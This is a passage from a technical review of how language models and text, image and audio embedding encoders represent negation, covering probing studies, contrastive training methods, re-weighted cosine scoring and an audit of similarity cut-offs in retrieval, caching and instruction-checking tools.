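Early evidence came from BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested it on 72 sentences based on a 1983 study of brain responses, such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". The test compared the probability of the subject's category, here "bird", with that of an unrelated category. BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in all the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones. For "A robin is a", the top five completions from the larger of two versions were, in order, "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". For "A robin is not a", they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

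A score of 0% means that adding "not" never made BERT prefer the unrelated word to "bird", though it may still have made "bird" less probable. BERT also did much better on sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". The larger version preferred the true word in every natural negated sentence and in none of the less natural ones. There were only 16 such items, and Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more common in the training text.

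Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a similar test on about 43,000 statements of fact. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot". In the two largest groups of facts, its top prediction stayed the same after negation in 45% and 54% of cases. The full rankings of possible words with and without negation had correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

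Any two sentences of the same form may produce similar rankings, so for comparison Kassner and Schütze also changed the subject, such as from Einstein to Newton in a sentence about a birthplace. Adding "not" had some effect on BERT's rankings, but in most groups of facts changing the subject had a larger one.

They also trained BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. When it learned only by filling in missing words, it got about 90% of the sentences from its training right but only 20% of new ones. After training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. The network can evidently learn what "not" does, at least in a tiny language, if the training task requires it.

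### What later language models do

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 comparison by Truong and others of GPT-3 and similar models, in which larger models were no better at negation than smaller ones and sometimes worse. Only training to follow instructions reduced the problem.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight newer models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain version correctly, they measured how often it repeated that answer to the negated one. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 71% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40% and Gemma 3 27B in 37%. Some repetitions may have a harmless cause, since few people would ask such a question on purpose and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. But the models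 repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which suggests that a strong association competes with the negation.

When the models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always in the right category, such as another city. The negation had therefore affected the answer without changing how the models handled the rest of the question.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

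In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure separately whether a model responds to a negation and whether it answers correctly. They use 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has one answer that fits the first prompt ("frog" in this example) and one that fits the second ("dog").

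Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer gets the higher score. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which replacing "indeed" with "not" shifts the scores towards "dog", by any amount. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 4 points on the first prompt and by 1 point on the second. The model fails on accuracy because it still prefers "frog", but it passes on sensitivity because the lead has shrunk. All six models that Zhou and colleagues tested, each with about 7 billion parameters, show this pattern:

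| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

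Sensitivity is a lenient measure, because a model would pass if "not" only made it less certain of "frog". The word "indeed" may also have raised the score of "frog" in the first prompt. The last column is stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues stopped the final token from drawing on earlier words in the later layers, so it kept only the information it had already gathered. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points. The earlier layers must therefore have contained useful information about the negation that later layers overrode. The gains are somewhat overstated, because the table gives results only for the best starting layer.

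### How the models process "not"

Zhou and colleagues traced negation in more detail in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4 of Llama, a probe on the last token of that phrase could distinguish negated from affirmative prompts almost perfectly, although it could have done so just by detecting the word "not".

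Around layer 14, attention carries information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Blocking attention around this layer sharply reduced accuracy. Blocking it around layer 17 increased accuracy, which suggests that the later layers promote words merely associated with the phrase, such as "frog" for "amphibian".

Zhou and colleagues then examined which words the attention outputs of the middle layers made more likely. For "not gas" they included "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" they included "inland". A language model labelled these words and found at least one that fitted the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples. In more than 30%, it found words for the negated concept itself among those that the outputs made less likely. The researchers conclude that the models mainly construct a representation of what "not gas" means,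 and to a lesser degree suppress "gas". The 80% figure may be too high, because an example counted if just one of the top ten words in any of nine layers fitted.

Yoon and colleagues describe a different balance, in which the model retrieves the original answer less strongly and promotes a favoured alternative from the same category, such as "Paris" for capitals. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. "Not a gas" has an obvious complement that a model can represent, while "not the capital of Spain" excludes one city and leaves thousands. Both studies find that the negation first affects other words in the prompt, and affects the final token mainly through them. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also traces the processing of negation to a few attention heads in the middle layers of a much smaller model.

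Yoon and colleagues also found a common direction for negation. In Gemma 3 12B, they measured how adding a negation changed the vector at the final token. The changes for different questions had an average cosine of 0.853 with their mean. Among questions where the negation had worked, the only ones tested, subtracting this mean from the vector restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The model therefore uses the direction, which a probe alone could not have shown.

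These models predict words and don't compare sentences by cosine, so the results show what a transformer's internal vectors can contain rather than what remains in a pooled sentence embedding. Encoders that match captions with pictures or sounds provide more relevant evidence, because they reduce each caption to one vector and compare it by cosine with the vector of the picture or sound.

### Image-and-text encoders

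CLIP places pictures and captions in the same space. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on photographs labelled with the objects they contain. For captions such as "a cat", CLIP ranked pictures with the object above those without it, with an AUROC of 0.88. Captions such as "no cat" should reverse the order, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. The AUROC for ranking pictures without the object first was 0.11, close to a complete inversion of the correct order.

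To test whether the text embedding contains the negation at all, Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many objects. The difference was 31% as long as an embedding. If both embeddings have length 1, the cosine between them is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. The differences had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other across objects, so "not" moves the embedding in a fairly consistent direction. When the team ranked pictures by this difference alone, those without the object tended to rank higher, with an AUROC of 0.70.

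Part of that 0.70 probably comes from the subtraction. The difference between two vectors of equal length always points partly away from the one subtracted, so it tends to give lower scores to pictures that match "X". To remove this effect, the team also tested only the part of the negated embedding at right angles to the plain one, and the AUROC was still about 0.65. It fell to 0.51 when they used one object's vector to rank pictures for another object. The useful information is therefore specific to the object, as expected, because a direction common to all negations cannot be used to identify which pictures lack a cat.

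Giving this perpendicular part more weight raised the AUROC for negated captions from 0.12 to 0.66. The rescoring method in *NSFL*, which nearly doubled BGE-Large's score on NevIR, does something similar for text by counting the difference between the negated and plain question vectors twice. In both cases, the embeddings contained information about the negation that the ordinary score hardly used.

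Amplification has limits, though. Alshehri and colleagues reached 0.89 by dropping the "no" from the caption and reversing the ranking for the object, so CLIP's embeddings contain much better information about what is present than about what a caption excludes. For captions of the form "neither A nor B", the part specific to the negation gave higher scores to pictures in which the named objects were present (AUROC 0.17), so amplifying it could not help.

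Alshehri and colleagues attribute the failure more to the scoring rule than to the encoder. However, cosine similarity can express a simple negation, because an encoder that gave "no cat" the exact opposite of the vector for "a cat" would reverse the ranking. The failure therefore also depends on where training places negated captions. Five fine-tuned versions of CLIP, most of them trained specifically on negation, still scored between 0.09 and 0.19.

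### Audio-and-text encoders

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, studied CLAP, which matches captions with recordings, and WAVE-7B, a newer encoder built on a large language model. They wrote 1,000 captions that each name two sounds and exclude a third, then measured how far changes to the wording moved the embedding. On a scale where an unrelated caption scores 0 and a paraphrase scores 1, changing "with no" to "with" scored 1.07 for CLAP and 1.05 for WAVE-7B. The caption with the opposite meaning was slightly closer to the original than the paraphrase was, although the paraphrase only reordered the two sounds and changed "no" to "without".

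The table gives the cosines after three changes. The figures in the first row follow approximately from the ratios that Kuan and Lee report.

| Change to the caption | CLAP | WAVE-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The excluded sound becomes present | about 0.87 | about 0.96 |
| A different sound is the excluded one | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| A different sound replaces one of the two present | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Kuan and Lee conclude that the encoders only weakly represent which sound a caption excludes. When distance is measured as one minus the cosine, changing which sound is excluded moves WAVE-7B's embedding a third as far as replacing a sound, which fits this conclusion well. In CLAP, the same change moves the embedding about 70% as far as a replacement, which is not negligible. Some of that movement may reflect word order, because the sounds also change places in the caption.

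Kuan and Lee tested whether any of this information affects the match, using pairs of recordings that differed only in whether they contained the excluded sound. CLAP scored the recording with that sound 0.072 higher on average when the caption was affirmative and 0.018 higher when it was negated. Adding "no" therefore removed three quarters of the difference but did not reverse it, much as the language models passed on sensitivity but failed on accuracy. WAVE-7B, a newer encoder, responded less to the negation, with the difference falling only from 0.022 to 0.016.

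A small remaining preference can be enough to produce very low accuracy. In a multiple-choice test on one set of recordings, where the right answer stated that a sound was absent, the encoders chose it between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### Predicting the embedding of a contradiction

If contradiction changes text embeddings in a regular way, a simple formula should predict the change. Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2024) needed such a formula in *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites* to represent Reddit comments that disagree with a post. They trained an affine map, which multiplies an embedding by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, on sentence pairs from the Stanford NLI dataset. In each pair, one sentence follows from a picture caption and the other contradicts it.

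On pairs kept out of training, the predicted embedding had an average cosine of 0.79 with the true one. Flipping the sign of every coordinate instead gave −0.12, which confirms that these embeddings do not place opposites in opposite directions. Flipping a vector's sign flips the sign of its cosine, so leaving the embeddings unchanged would have given 0.12. The map did much better than this baseline, so it learned a good deal about how the two embeddings are related.

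But a starting cosine of 0.12 is far below what encoders usually give a sentence and its negation. The annotators wrote the two sentences separately, so the pairs can differ by much more than a "not". The map may partly have learned what people tend to write when asked for a false description of a picture. Pairs that differ only in a negation would better test whether the encoder represents "not" consistently.

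## Training and re-weighting that make embeddings sensitive to negation

Comparisons between released encoders suggest that training data strongly affect how an encoder treats negation, but these encoders usually differ in several ways at once. Experiments that modify a single encoder or how its vectors are compared give stronger evidence. If an encoder separates a sentence from its negation only after further training on negated sentences, its earlier training data were at least part of the reason it failed before. Some researchers instead leave the encoder unchanged and change only how they compare its vectors. If that improves the separation, the vectors must already have contained information about the negation.

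### A negated sentence as a hard negative

The usual method trains an encoder on triples. Each triple has an anchor sentence a, a positive p that should be close to it, and a hard negative n that should be further away. In an example from Truong and colleagues, the anchor is "I will go to school", the positive is "I will probably go to school" and the hard negative is "I will not go to school". The contrastive loss for one triple is

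L = −log [ e^(cos(a,p)/τ) / ( e^(cos(a,p)/τ) + e^(cos(a,n)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(a,x)/τ) ) ]

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over the unrelated sentences x in the batch.

Suppose the encoder starts with a cosine of 0.88 for the positive and 0.96 for the negation, and the temperature is 0.05. Unrelated sentences with cosines near 0.10 add almost nothing to the total, so the positive's share is 1/(1 + e^1.6), or 0.17, and the loss is 1.78. Training raises cos(a,p) and lowers cos(a,n) in proportion to the negation's share, which is initially 0.83. Once the cosines reach 0.90 and 0.70, that share is 0.02 and training has almost no further effect. The negation is then clearly below the positive but still much closer to the anchor than an unrelated sentence is.

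The positive and the negation have nearly the same words, so the encoder can reduce this loss only by letting "not" affect the vector. But it doesn't have to learn what "not" applies to. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) makes this argument about encoders that match captions with pictures. Training captions such as "a dog without a cat" all contain "without", but each object is excluded in only a few of them. If a caption's embedding is roughly a sum of contributions from its words, the encoder mostly learns a general shift for "without". That shift lowers the scores of pictures with cats, but it equally lowers the scores of pictures with other things the caption doesn't mention. A transformer doesn't have to add up its words in this way, but at least one such encoder, ConCLIP, seems to have learned the general shift. Its embeddings of "not X" are almost the same for every X.

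### Soft negatives

A sentence and its negation share a topic, so pushing them as far apart as two unrelated sentences may be too much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SNCSE*, used negations as "soft negatives" instead. They took a million sentences from English Wikipedia and used software to negate each one by adding a word such as "not". As in the label-free version of SimCSE, the positive was the same sentence encoded a second time. To the usual contrastive loss they added a small penalty based on the difference d = cos(a,n) − cos(a,p):

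penalty = max(0, d + 0.1) + max(0, −d − 0.3)

The penalty is zero when the negation scores between 0.1 and 0.3 below the positive. If the positive scores 0.98 and the negation 0.93, then d, the negation's score minus the positive's, is −0.05 and the penalty is 0.05. If the negation falls to 0.50, d is −0.48 and the penalty is 0.18. The penalty therefore trains the encoder to score the negation below the positive, but not too far below.

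Wang and colleagues compared this with three other ways of treating the negations, using BERT-base and the average correlation with human ratings on seven datasets:

| Role of the negation in training | Average correlation (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 78.21 |
| Positive | 77.11 |
| Ordinary hard negative | 74.37 |
| Soft negative | 78.97 |

The datasets contain few contradictions, so the low score for ordinary hard negatives doesn't mean that this encoder handled negation badly. It could have separated negations better than the other encoders and still scored low because it did worse on the other examples.

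The gain from soft negatives was also uneven across datasets. The correlation rose by 4.1 points on SICK, fell by 0.9 on the 2012 STS data, and changed by between −0.1 and 1.1 on the other five datasets. The study's three other networks show the same pattern, with gains of 3.1 to 5.3 points on SICK and small losses on the 2012 data. SICK rates relatedness and also labels contradictions, so it may contain more pairs that the new training affects.

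The penalty had only a modest effect on negations themselves. Wang and colleagues negated 5,000 sentences and plotted the cosine similarity between each negation and its original. The distribution peaked at 0.98 without the penalty and at 0.90 with it, which is just far enough below the score of an identical sentence for the penalty to fall to zero. For SimCSE, which had no negated sentences in training, the peak was at 0.93.

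Training on "not" did not fix errors with antonyms or word order either. When 3,750 sentence pairs were ranked from least to most similar, "I oppose the death penalty" and "This is why I support the death penalty" ranked 636th by people's ratings but 3,475th by the encoder's, one of its worst errors. Another was "A person is kicking a monkey" and "A monkey is kicking a person", which ranked 1,140th of 4,927 by people's ratings and 4,869th by the encoder's. Nothing in the added data trained the encoder to separate such pairs.

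### NegMPNet and the CANNOT data

In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) wanted a score for machine-written text that would drop when the text contradicted a reference. They built a dataset called CANNOT, mostly from 14,970 Wikipedia claims with refutations. Many refutations also changed other facts, so the team kept only pairs with a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.55 and similar lengths. They added about 2,100 software-negated online reviews and a few hundred contradictions from NLI test sets. A language model then paraphrased every original sentence. CANNOT includes each pair in both orders, for a total of 68,780 pairs, half of them negated and half equivalent.

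The team trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on this data and some human-rated translations to produce NegMPNet. They tested both models on DEMETR, a set of translations with deliberate errors, and measured how much each kind of error lowered the cosine similarity with a correct translation. Negation errors lowered it by an average of 0.14 with the original model and 0.65 with NegMPNet. For antonym errors, the average drop increased from 0.07 to 0.24, probably because the refutations include antonyms.

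However, the drop for replacing a name fell from 0.12 to 0.04, and the drop for removing one fell from 0.07 to 0.02. NegMPNet became more sensitive to whether a sentence affirms or denies something and less sensitive to whom it is about. Search depends on names, and NegMPNet's score on search tasks fell from 43.10 to 36.12. Because the average across all kinds of task hardly changed, Anschütz and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm general quality, but this does not hold for search.

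### HedgeMPNet

Truong and colleagues started from the same encoder but used more varied data. They had GPT-3.5 negate each sentence in four ways: by negating the verb, using a word such as "no", adding a negating prefix or suffix, and using an antonym. The prompt's example of a negating prefix, "The non-flying plane is not in the clouds", also contains "not", so the four kinds overlap somewhat in the data.

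The positives are hedged sentences, which express the same claim with less certainty. GPT-3.5 wrote two for each anchor, one with a single word such as "reportedly" and one with a phrase such as "not entirely clear". Many of these phrases contain "not", which should make it harder for the encoder to learn that any "not" signals a contradiction. But the single hedging words include "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible", which may deny the original claim rather than weaken it, so some of the positives are probably wrong.

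After removing texts that differed too much from their anchors, the team had 31,000 anchors. Each anchor has four negations and two hedges, which combine into eight triples, for a total of 248,000 triples. The table compares the resulting encoder, HedgeMPNet, with its base model and with NegMPNet. The last five rows come from MTEB, a standard benchmark of 56 English datasets for testing embeddings.

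| Test | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.10 | 18.08 | 40.56 |
| ExcluIR | 69.29 | 46.76 | 73.09 |
| MTEB average | 58.79 | 56.82 | 57.14 |
| MTEB classification | 65.07 | 70.83 | 69.74 |
| MTEB similarity ratings | 80.28 | 77.58 | 77.49 |
| MTEB clustering | 43.69 | 38.45 | 36.88 |
| MTEB retrieval | 43.10 | 36.12 | 35.75 |

HedgeMPNet gets both questions right for five times as many NevIR pairs as its base model, although it uses the same network and was not trained on NevIR. Its MTEB average falls by only 1.65 points because gains in classification partly offset losses elsewhere, including a 7.35-point drop in retrieval.

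Truong and colleagues then trained versions with only part of the new data. The retrieval scores below come from fewer MTEB datasets, so they differ from those above.

| New training data | NevIR | ExcluIR | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.10 | 69.29 | 48.46 |
| Negations only | 35.72 | 76.10 | 30.88 |
| Hedges only | 9.83 | 64.83 | 48.79 |
| Both | 40.56 | 73.09 | 34.61 |

The new negations cause most of the gain on NevIR and also the loss in retrieval. Further training alone does not explain either change, because the model trained with only hedges added scored close to the base model on both. Its training data still included hard negatives from the source dataset, which seem to be mostly plain verbal negations. If so, the comparison shows the value of varied negations more than the value of negations in general.

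Truong and colleagues conclude that combining negations and hedges works best. This holds for NevIR, but across all four of their negation tests, the version with only negations averaged 55.57 and the combined version 54.17. The hedges mainly helped preserve general performance. As few as 10,000 triples improved the negation scores, and more triples improved them further but increasingly reduced general performance. The team found the best balance at about 150,000 triples.

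### Fine-tuning on NevIR

Training directly on NevIR gives larger gains and larger losses. Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned several systems on its 948 training pairs, then tested them on new NevIR pairs and on 500 ordinary web queries from MS MARCO. They measured MS MARCO performance by mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results. They chose when to stop training in two ways, by the NevIR score alone and by the average of the two scores.

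| System | Stopping rule | NevIR | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-mpnet (bi-encoder) | NevIR only | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| multi-qa-mpnet (bi-encoder) | both | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| MonoT5-base (cross-encoder) | NevIR only | 71.3% | 0.16 |
| MonoT5-base (cross-encoder) | both | 71.6% | 0.30 |

The bi-encoder had scored 11.1% before this training. The training raised that score but made ordinary search worse, where a score of 0.06 means that the right passage was rarely near the top. Using both scores to decide when to stop training recovered much of the loss and lowered the NevIR score by only 1.2 points, so at least part of the damage was avoidable. The fine-tuned encoder was poor at matching exact terms and ranked passages about other well-known people above those about the person in the query. NegMPNet's weaker response to changed names seems to be the same problem.

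The improvement on NevIR mostly did not carry over to ExcluIR, whose queries name something to leave out. Training on either dataset did not help with the other for the bi-encoder, ColBERT or a Mistral list re-ranker. Only MonoT5-base improved on each dataset after training on the other. Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute this to the model's size and to its processing the query and document together, but Mistral is larger and also processes them together, so that can't be the whole explanation. Training on both datasets at once gave the best or nearly the best results on each.

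Narrow training data may explain the poor transfer, since HedgeMPNet improved on both tests without training on either. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* reports that data balanced across types of negation speeds up learning on NevIR. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) argues that affixal negations are especially useful in training.

### What search and fact-checking need

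Some of the losses come from forgetting, as with the names, and better training could avoid them. But there is also a conflict between tasks. Someone searching for whether a drug is safe in pregnancy probably wants to see studies on both sides, so a claim and its denial should be close together. A fact-checker checking whether a source supports a claim needs them far apart, so a single cosine similarity can't serve both tasks.

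Weller and colleagues accept that a first search stage may ignore negation if a later stage sorts the results. In Sahoo and colleagues' medical system, filtering embedding results for negation words helped find contradicting abstracts but made supporting ones harder to find. They therefore kept the filter for contradictions and ran a separate search for support, which re-ranked the first 100 abstracts with a cross-encoder. On their development data, this search reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.810.

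### Re-weighting the coordinates

Cao avoids the conflict by keeping the encoder as it is and changing the comparison only for tasks that depend on negation. The method needs triples of a text T, a paraphrase P and a negation N. Each coordinate k contributes a definite amount to the paraphrase's lead over the negation:

v_k = T_k P_k / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − T_k N_k / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

A positive v_k means that the coordinate favours the paraphrase. Cao averages v_k over all the training triples, divides the averages by the largest one to get v̄_k, and computes a weight for each coordinate:

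w_k = e^(a v̄_k) / Σ_i e^(a v̄_i)

The method then multiplies each embedding by these weights, coordinate by coordinate, before computing the cosine. The constant a controls the strength of the re-weighting. At a = 0, all the weights are equal and the result is the ordinary cosine.

Suppose, for example, that an embedding has three coordinates, where the first mainly reflects wording, the second topic, and the third whether the text affirms or denies something. All three vectors below have length 3, and a is 0.5. The table omits the denominator of the weights, which scales them all equally and so does not affect the cosine.

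| Coordinate | T | P | N | v_k | v̄_k | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 2 | −1 | 2 | −0.67 | −2 | 0.37 |
| Topic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Affirms or denies | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.65 |

Before weighting, the cosine with T is 4/9 (0.44) for the paraphrase and 7/9 (0.78) for the negation. After weighting, it is 0.88 for the paraphrase and 0.25 for the negation. The weights come from this same triple, so a real test needs new triples.

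Cao tested eight recent encoders on highly rated pairs from the STS Benchmark, where each encoder had to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Average accuracy rose from 77.25% to 81.93%, with gains ranging from 0.9 points for gte-base-en-v1.5 to 6.9 for bge-large-en-v1.5. The correlation with human ratings fell from 86.63 to 85.66.

The same weights helped less on SemAntoNeg, which combines negation with antonyms, raising the average from 58.64% to 61.02%. Weights that Cao learned from 200 SemAntoNeg items worked much better, raising the average on the remaining items from 59.22% to 73.74%. Training on 1,000 items added only another 1.4 points. With 200 items, the average for three encoders built on large language models rose from 65.11% to 76.98%. The best of them, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, improved from 81.78% to 87.43%.

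These gains are good evidence that the embeddings contain information about negation that ordinary cosine underuses, because the weights add no information about any particular sentence. The large difference between the two sets of weights suggests that some of the improvement is specific to SemAntoNeg, where many items share the same adjectives. Re-weighting is also limited by the encoder. With 200 items, all-mpnet-base-v2 rose from 32% to 45%, far below the 93.6% of the best NLI-trained encoder. The method can only scale individual coordinates, so it may miss information that lies along a direction combining many of them.

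### Moving the query

Several methods from 2026 adjust the query instead. *DEO* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split a query into what the user wants and what to exclude. For "show me the latest earnings forecast, but exclude 2024 results", the wanted parts include "earnings forecast for 2025" and the excluded parts include "2024 earnings". The method embeds these parts and moves the query's vector towards the wanted ones and away from the excluded ones, with a third term that keeps the vector near its starting point. When wanted and excluded parts have equal weight, this roughly adds a multiple of the difference between their average vectors to the query's vector.

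With BGE-large, the method raised mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.630 to 0.733 on NegConstraint, a set of queries with exclusions. On NevIR, it raised the share of correct pairs only from 25.5% to 27.8%. This makes sense because the two documents in a NevIR pair contain different claims about the same things. The rescoring method in *NSFL*, which compares the negated question with its plain version, had reached 50.8% with the same encoder.

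Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, subtract each document's similarity to the excluded concept from its score. On ExcluIR, this retrieved fewer excluded documents, but stronger subtraction also lost some of the wanted ones. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds a direction for negation in CLIP's text encoder, clearest in the middle layers, and shifts caption representations along it without retraining.

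### Embeddings conditioned on an instruction

Some newer encoders accept an instruction with the query, such as "Find arguments supporting" followed by a claim. In principle this resolves the conflict between tasks, because the same claim can have one vector for finding support and another for finding objections. But each document still has only one stored vector, which must reflect the side the document takes.

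Encoders often make little use of the instruction. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) tested a small Qwen embedding model with relevant and irrelevant instructions. On one dataset, relevant instructions clearly did better than irrelevant ones, but on another the best irrelevant ones did just as well.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested three encoders on finding arguments for or against a claim. When Qwen3-Embedding-8B was used without further training, 39.7% of the arguments it retrieved were on topic but had the wrong stance. Removing the word "supporting" or "attacking" from the query hardly changed its scores. Adding a cross-encoder from the same family reduced the errors only to 38.5%, so processing both texts together does not help much if training never rewarded attention to the instruction.

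Sparacino and colleagues then trained the encoders with arguments from the wrong side as hard negatives. The share of Qwen's results from the wrong side fell to 2%, but on another set of arguments the share on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. The encoder had learned to rely more on words of support or attack and less on the claim itself. The team calls this "topical collapse", and it resembles NegMPNet's loss of sensitivity to names.

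To fix this, they changed the mix of negatives so that only a third took the wrong side on the right topic and the rest were about other claims. They also had a language model rewrite some arguments to reverse their stance while keeping most of the wording. This raised the average Jaccard overlap between opposing arguments from 0.09 to 0.59, so the encoder could not tell them apart by unrelated differences in vocabulary. On a separate test set, the share of Qwen's results on the wrong topic fell from 11.7% to 7.8%, and 84.5% of its results had both the right topic and the right stance.

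The two smaller encoders could not stay good at matching both topic and side. The mixed negatives cut Instructor-XL's wrong-topic results from 10.1% to 5.1%, but raised its wrong-side results from 17.5% to 31.4%, most of the way back to the 41.1% it had started with.

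## Similarity thresholds and metrics in working systems

A retrained encoder or a re-weighted cosine only helps an application that uses one. Many applications take an encoder as it is and compare its cosines with a fixed cut-off. Frias audited several tools that work this way:

| Tool | What it decides | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's redundancy filter | whether two documents are duplicates | 0.95 |
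| A semantic cache | whether a stored answer fits a new question | 0.80 |
| LlamaIndex's similarity evaluator | whether an answer matches the reference answer | 0.80 |
| A check in a deployed system | whether a rewritten instruction still says the same thing | 0.60 |

A semantic cache reuses an earlier answer when a new question is similar enough, which saves money. If it treats "Which plants are toxic to cats?" and "Which plants are not toxic to cats?" as the same question, a user who asks the second after someone has asked the first gets a list of toxic plants. A redundancy filter keeps only one of two similar documents, so it can remove the only document that disagrees with the rest.

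Frias also searched code for other checks of this kind and found 36 candidates. Of the 11 that Frias read, nine were real checks, with cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95. The same cut-off can have very different effects with different encoders. Judging by Parupudi's baselines, a cut-off of 0.60 would accept most unrelated pairs with E5-large and very few with all-mpnet-base-v2.

### A check that approved every edit

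The deployed check raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning and 15 rewrites that preserved it. These examples came in two sets. A language model wrote the second set in a separate session, without access to the first set or the project's code.

The check flagged none of the 56 edits and none of the 15 faithful rewrites. One edit replaced "Withhold" with "Administer" in "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and scored 0.9608. The edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993, so no score came near the cut-off.

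A higher cut-off would not have solved the problem. To catch the edit that scored 0.9997, the check would also have had to flag every faithful rewrite. Even when Frias chose the best cut-off using the test data themselves, the check's balanced accuracy was only 0.573 on the first set and 0.550 on the second, compared with 0.5 for a check that approves everything.

Some kinds of edit were harder to detect than others. The table gives the AUROC for separating faithful rewrites from each kind.

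| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The check handled weakened obligations and changed quantities much worse than negation. This fits the theory that words from similar contexts get similar vectors, because "must" and "should" can fill the same gap in almost any instruction, as can two different doses. Each kind of change has only a few examples, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, a developer who tested such a check only by adding "not" to sentences could miss its worst failures.

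### Default cut-offs on balanced pairs

The deployed check used a single encoder and a cut-off that was unusually low for that encoder's scores. Frias tested whether other combinations did better by applying five cut-offs from existing tools and vendor advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) to the 80 pairs that balance meaning against word overlap. With nine encoder configurations and two tasks, this gave 90 combinations. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

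Frias also ran the toolkits' own components, at their default settings, on test pairs. Depending on the encoder, the answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, and it accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. In 20% to 90% of cases, the redundancy filter removed a document that disagreed with the one it kept. Frias designed the pairs to be difficult, so these rates would probably be lower in an ordinary document collection, where texts with similar wording and opposite meanings are rarer. None of the four components' test suites included such a pair, so their developers' tests could not have revealed the problem.

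Methods without a fixed cut-off failed in similar ways. Software that looked for paraphrases by searching for the most similar texts returned the wrong pair 20% to 40% of the time. Another tool splits a document wherever the similarity between neighbouring passages drops. It missed all 20 reversals with every encoder. A third pipeline replaced cosine with a distance in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, but this could not change any ranking. Its embeddings all had length 1, so the projection put them at the same distance from the centre, where a larger cosine always means a smaller hyperbolic distance.

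### Three attempted repairs

Frias tried three repairs. The first replaced the encoder with mxbai, one of the two best at detecting reversals when overlap was equal. The second combined cosine with Jaccard overlap, so that the check could require a higher cosine for texts that shared more words. Frias fitted these two repairs to the balanced pairs and tested them on the two sets of edited instructions. The third used a cross-encoder trained on NLI.

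| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Different encoder (balanced accuracy) | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with word overlap (balanced accuracy) | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI cross-encoder (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias predicted that the combined rule would reach at least 0.70 on the second set. The rule fell short because overlap was related to meaning differently in the two sets. A developer who tested the rule only on the first set would have thought it worked.

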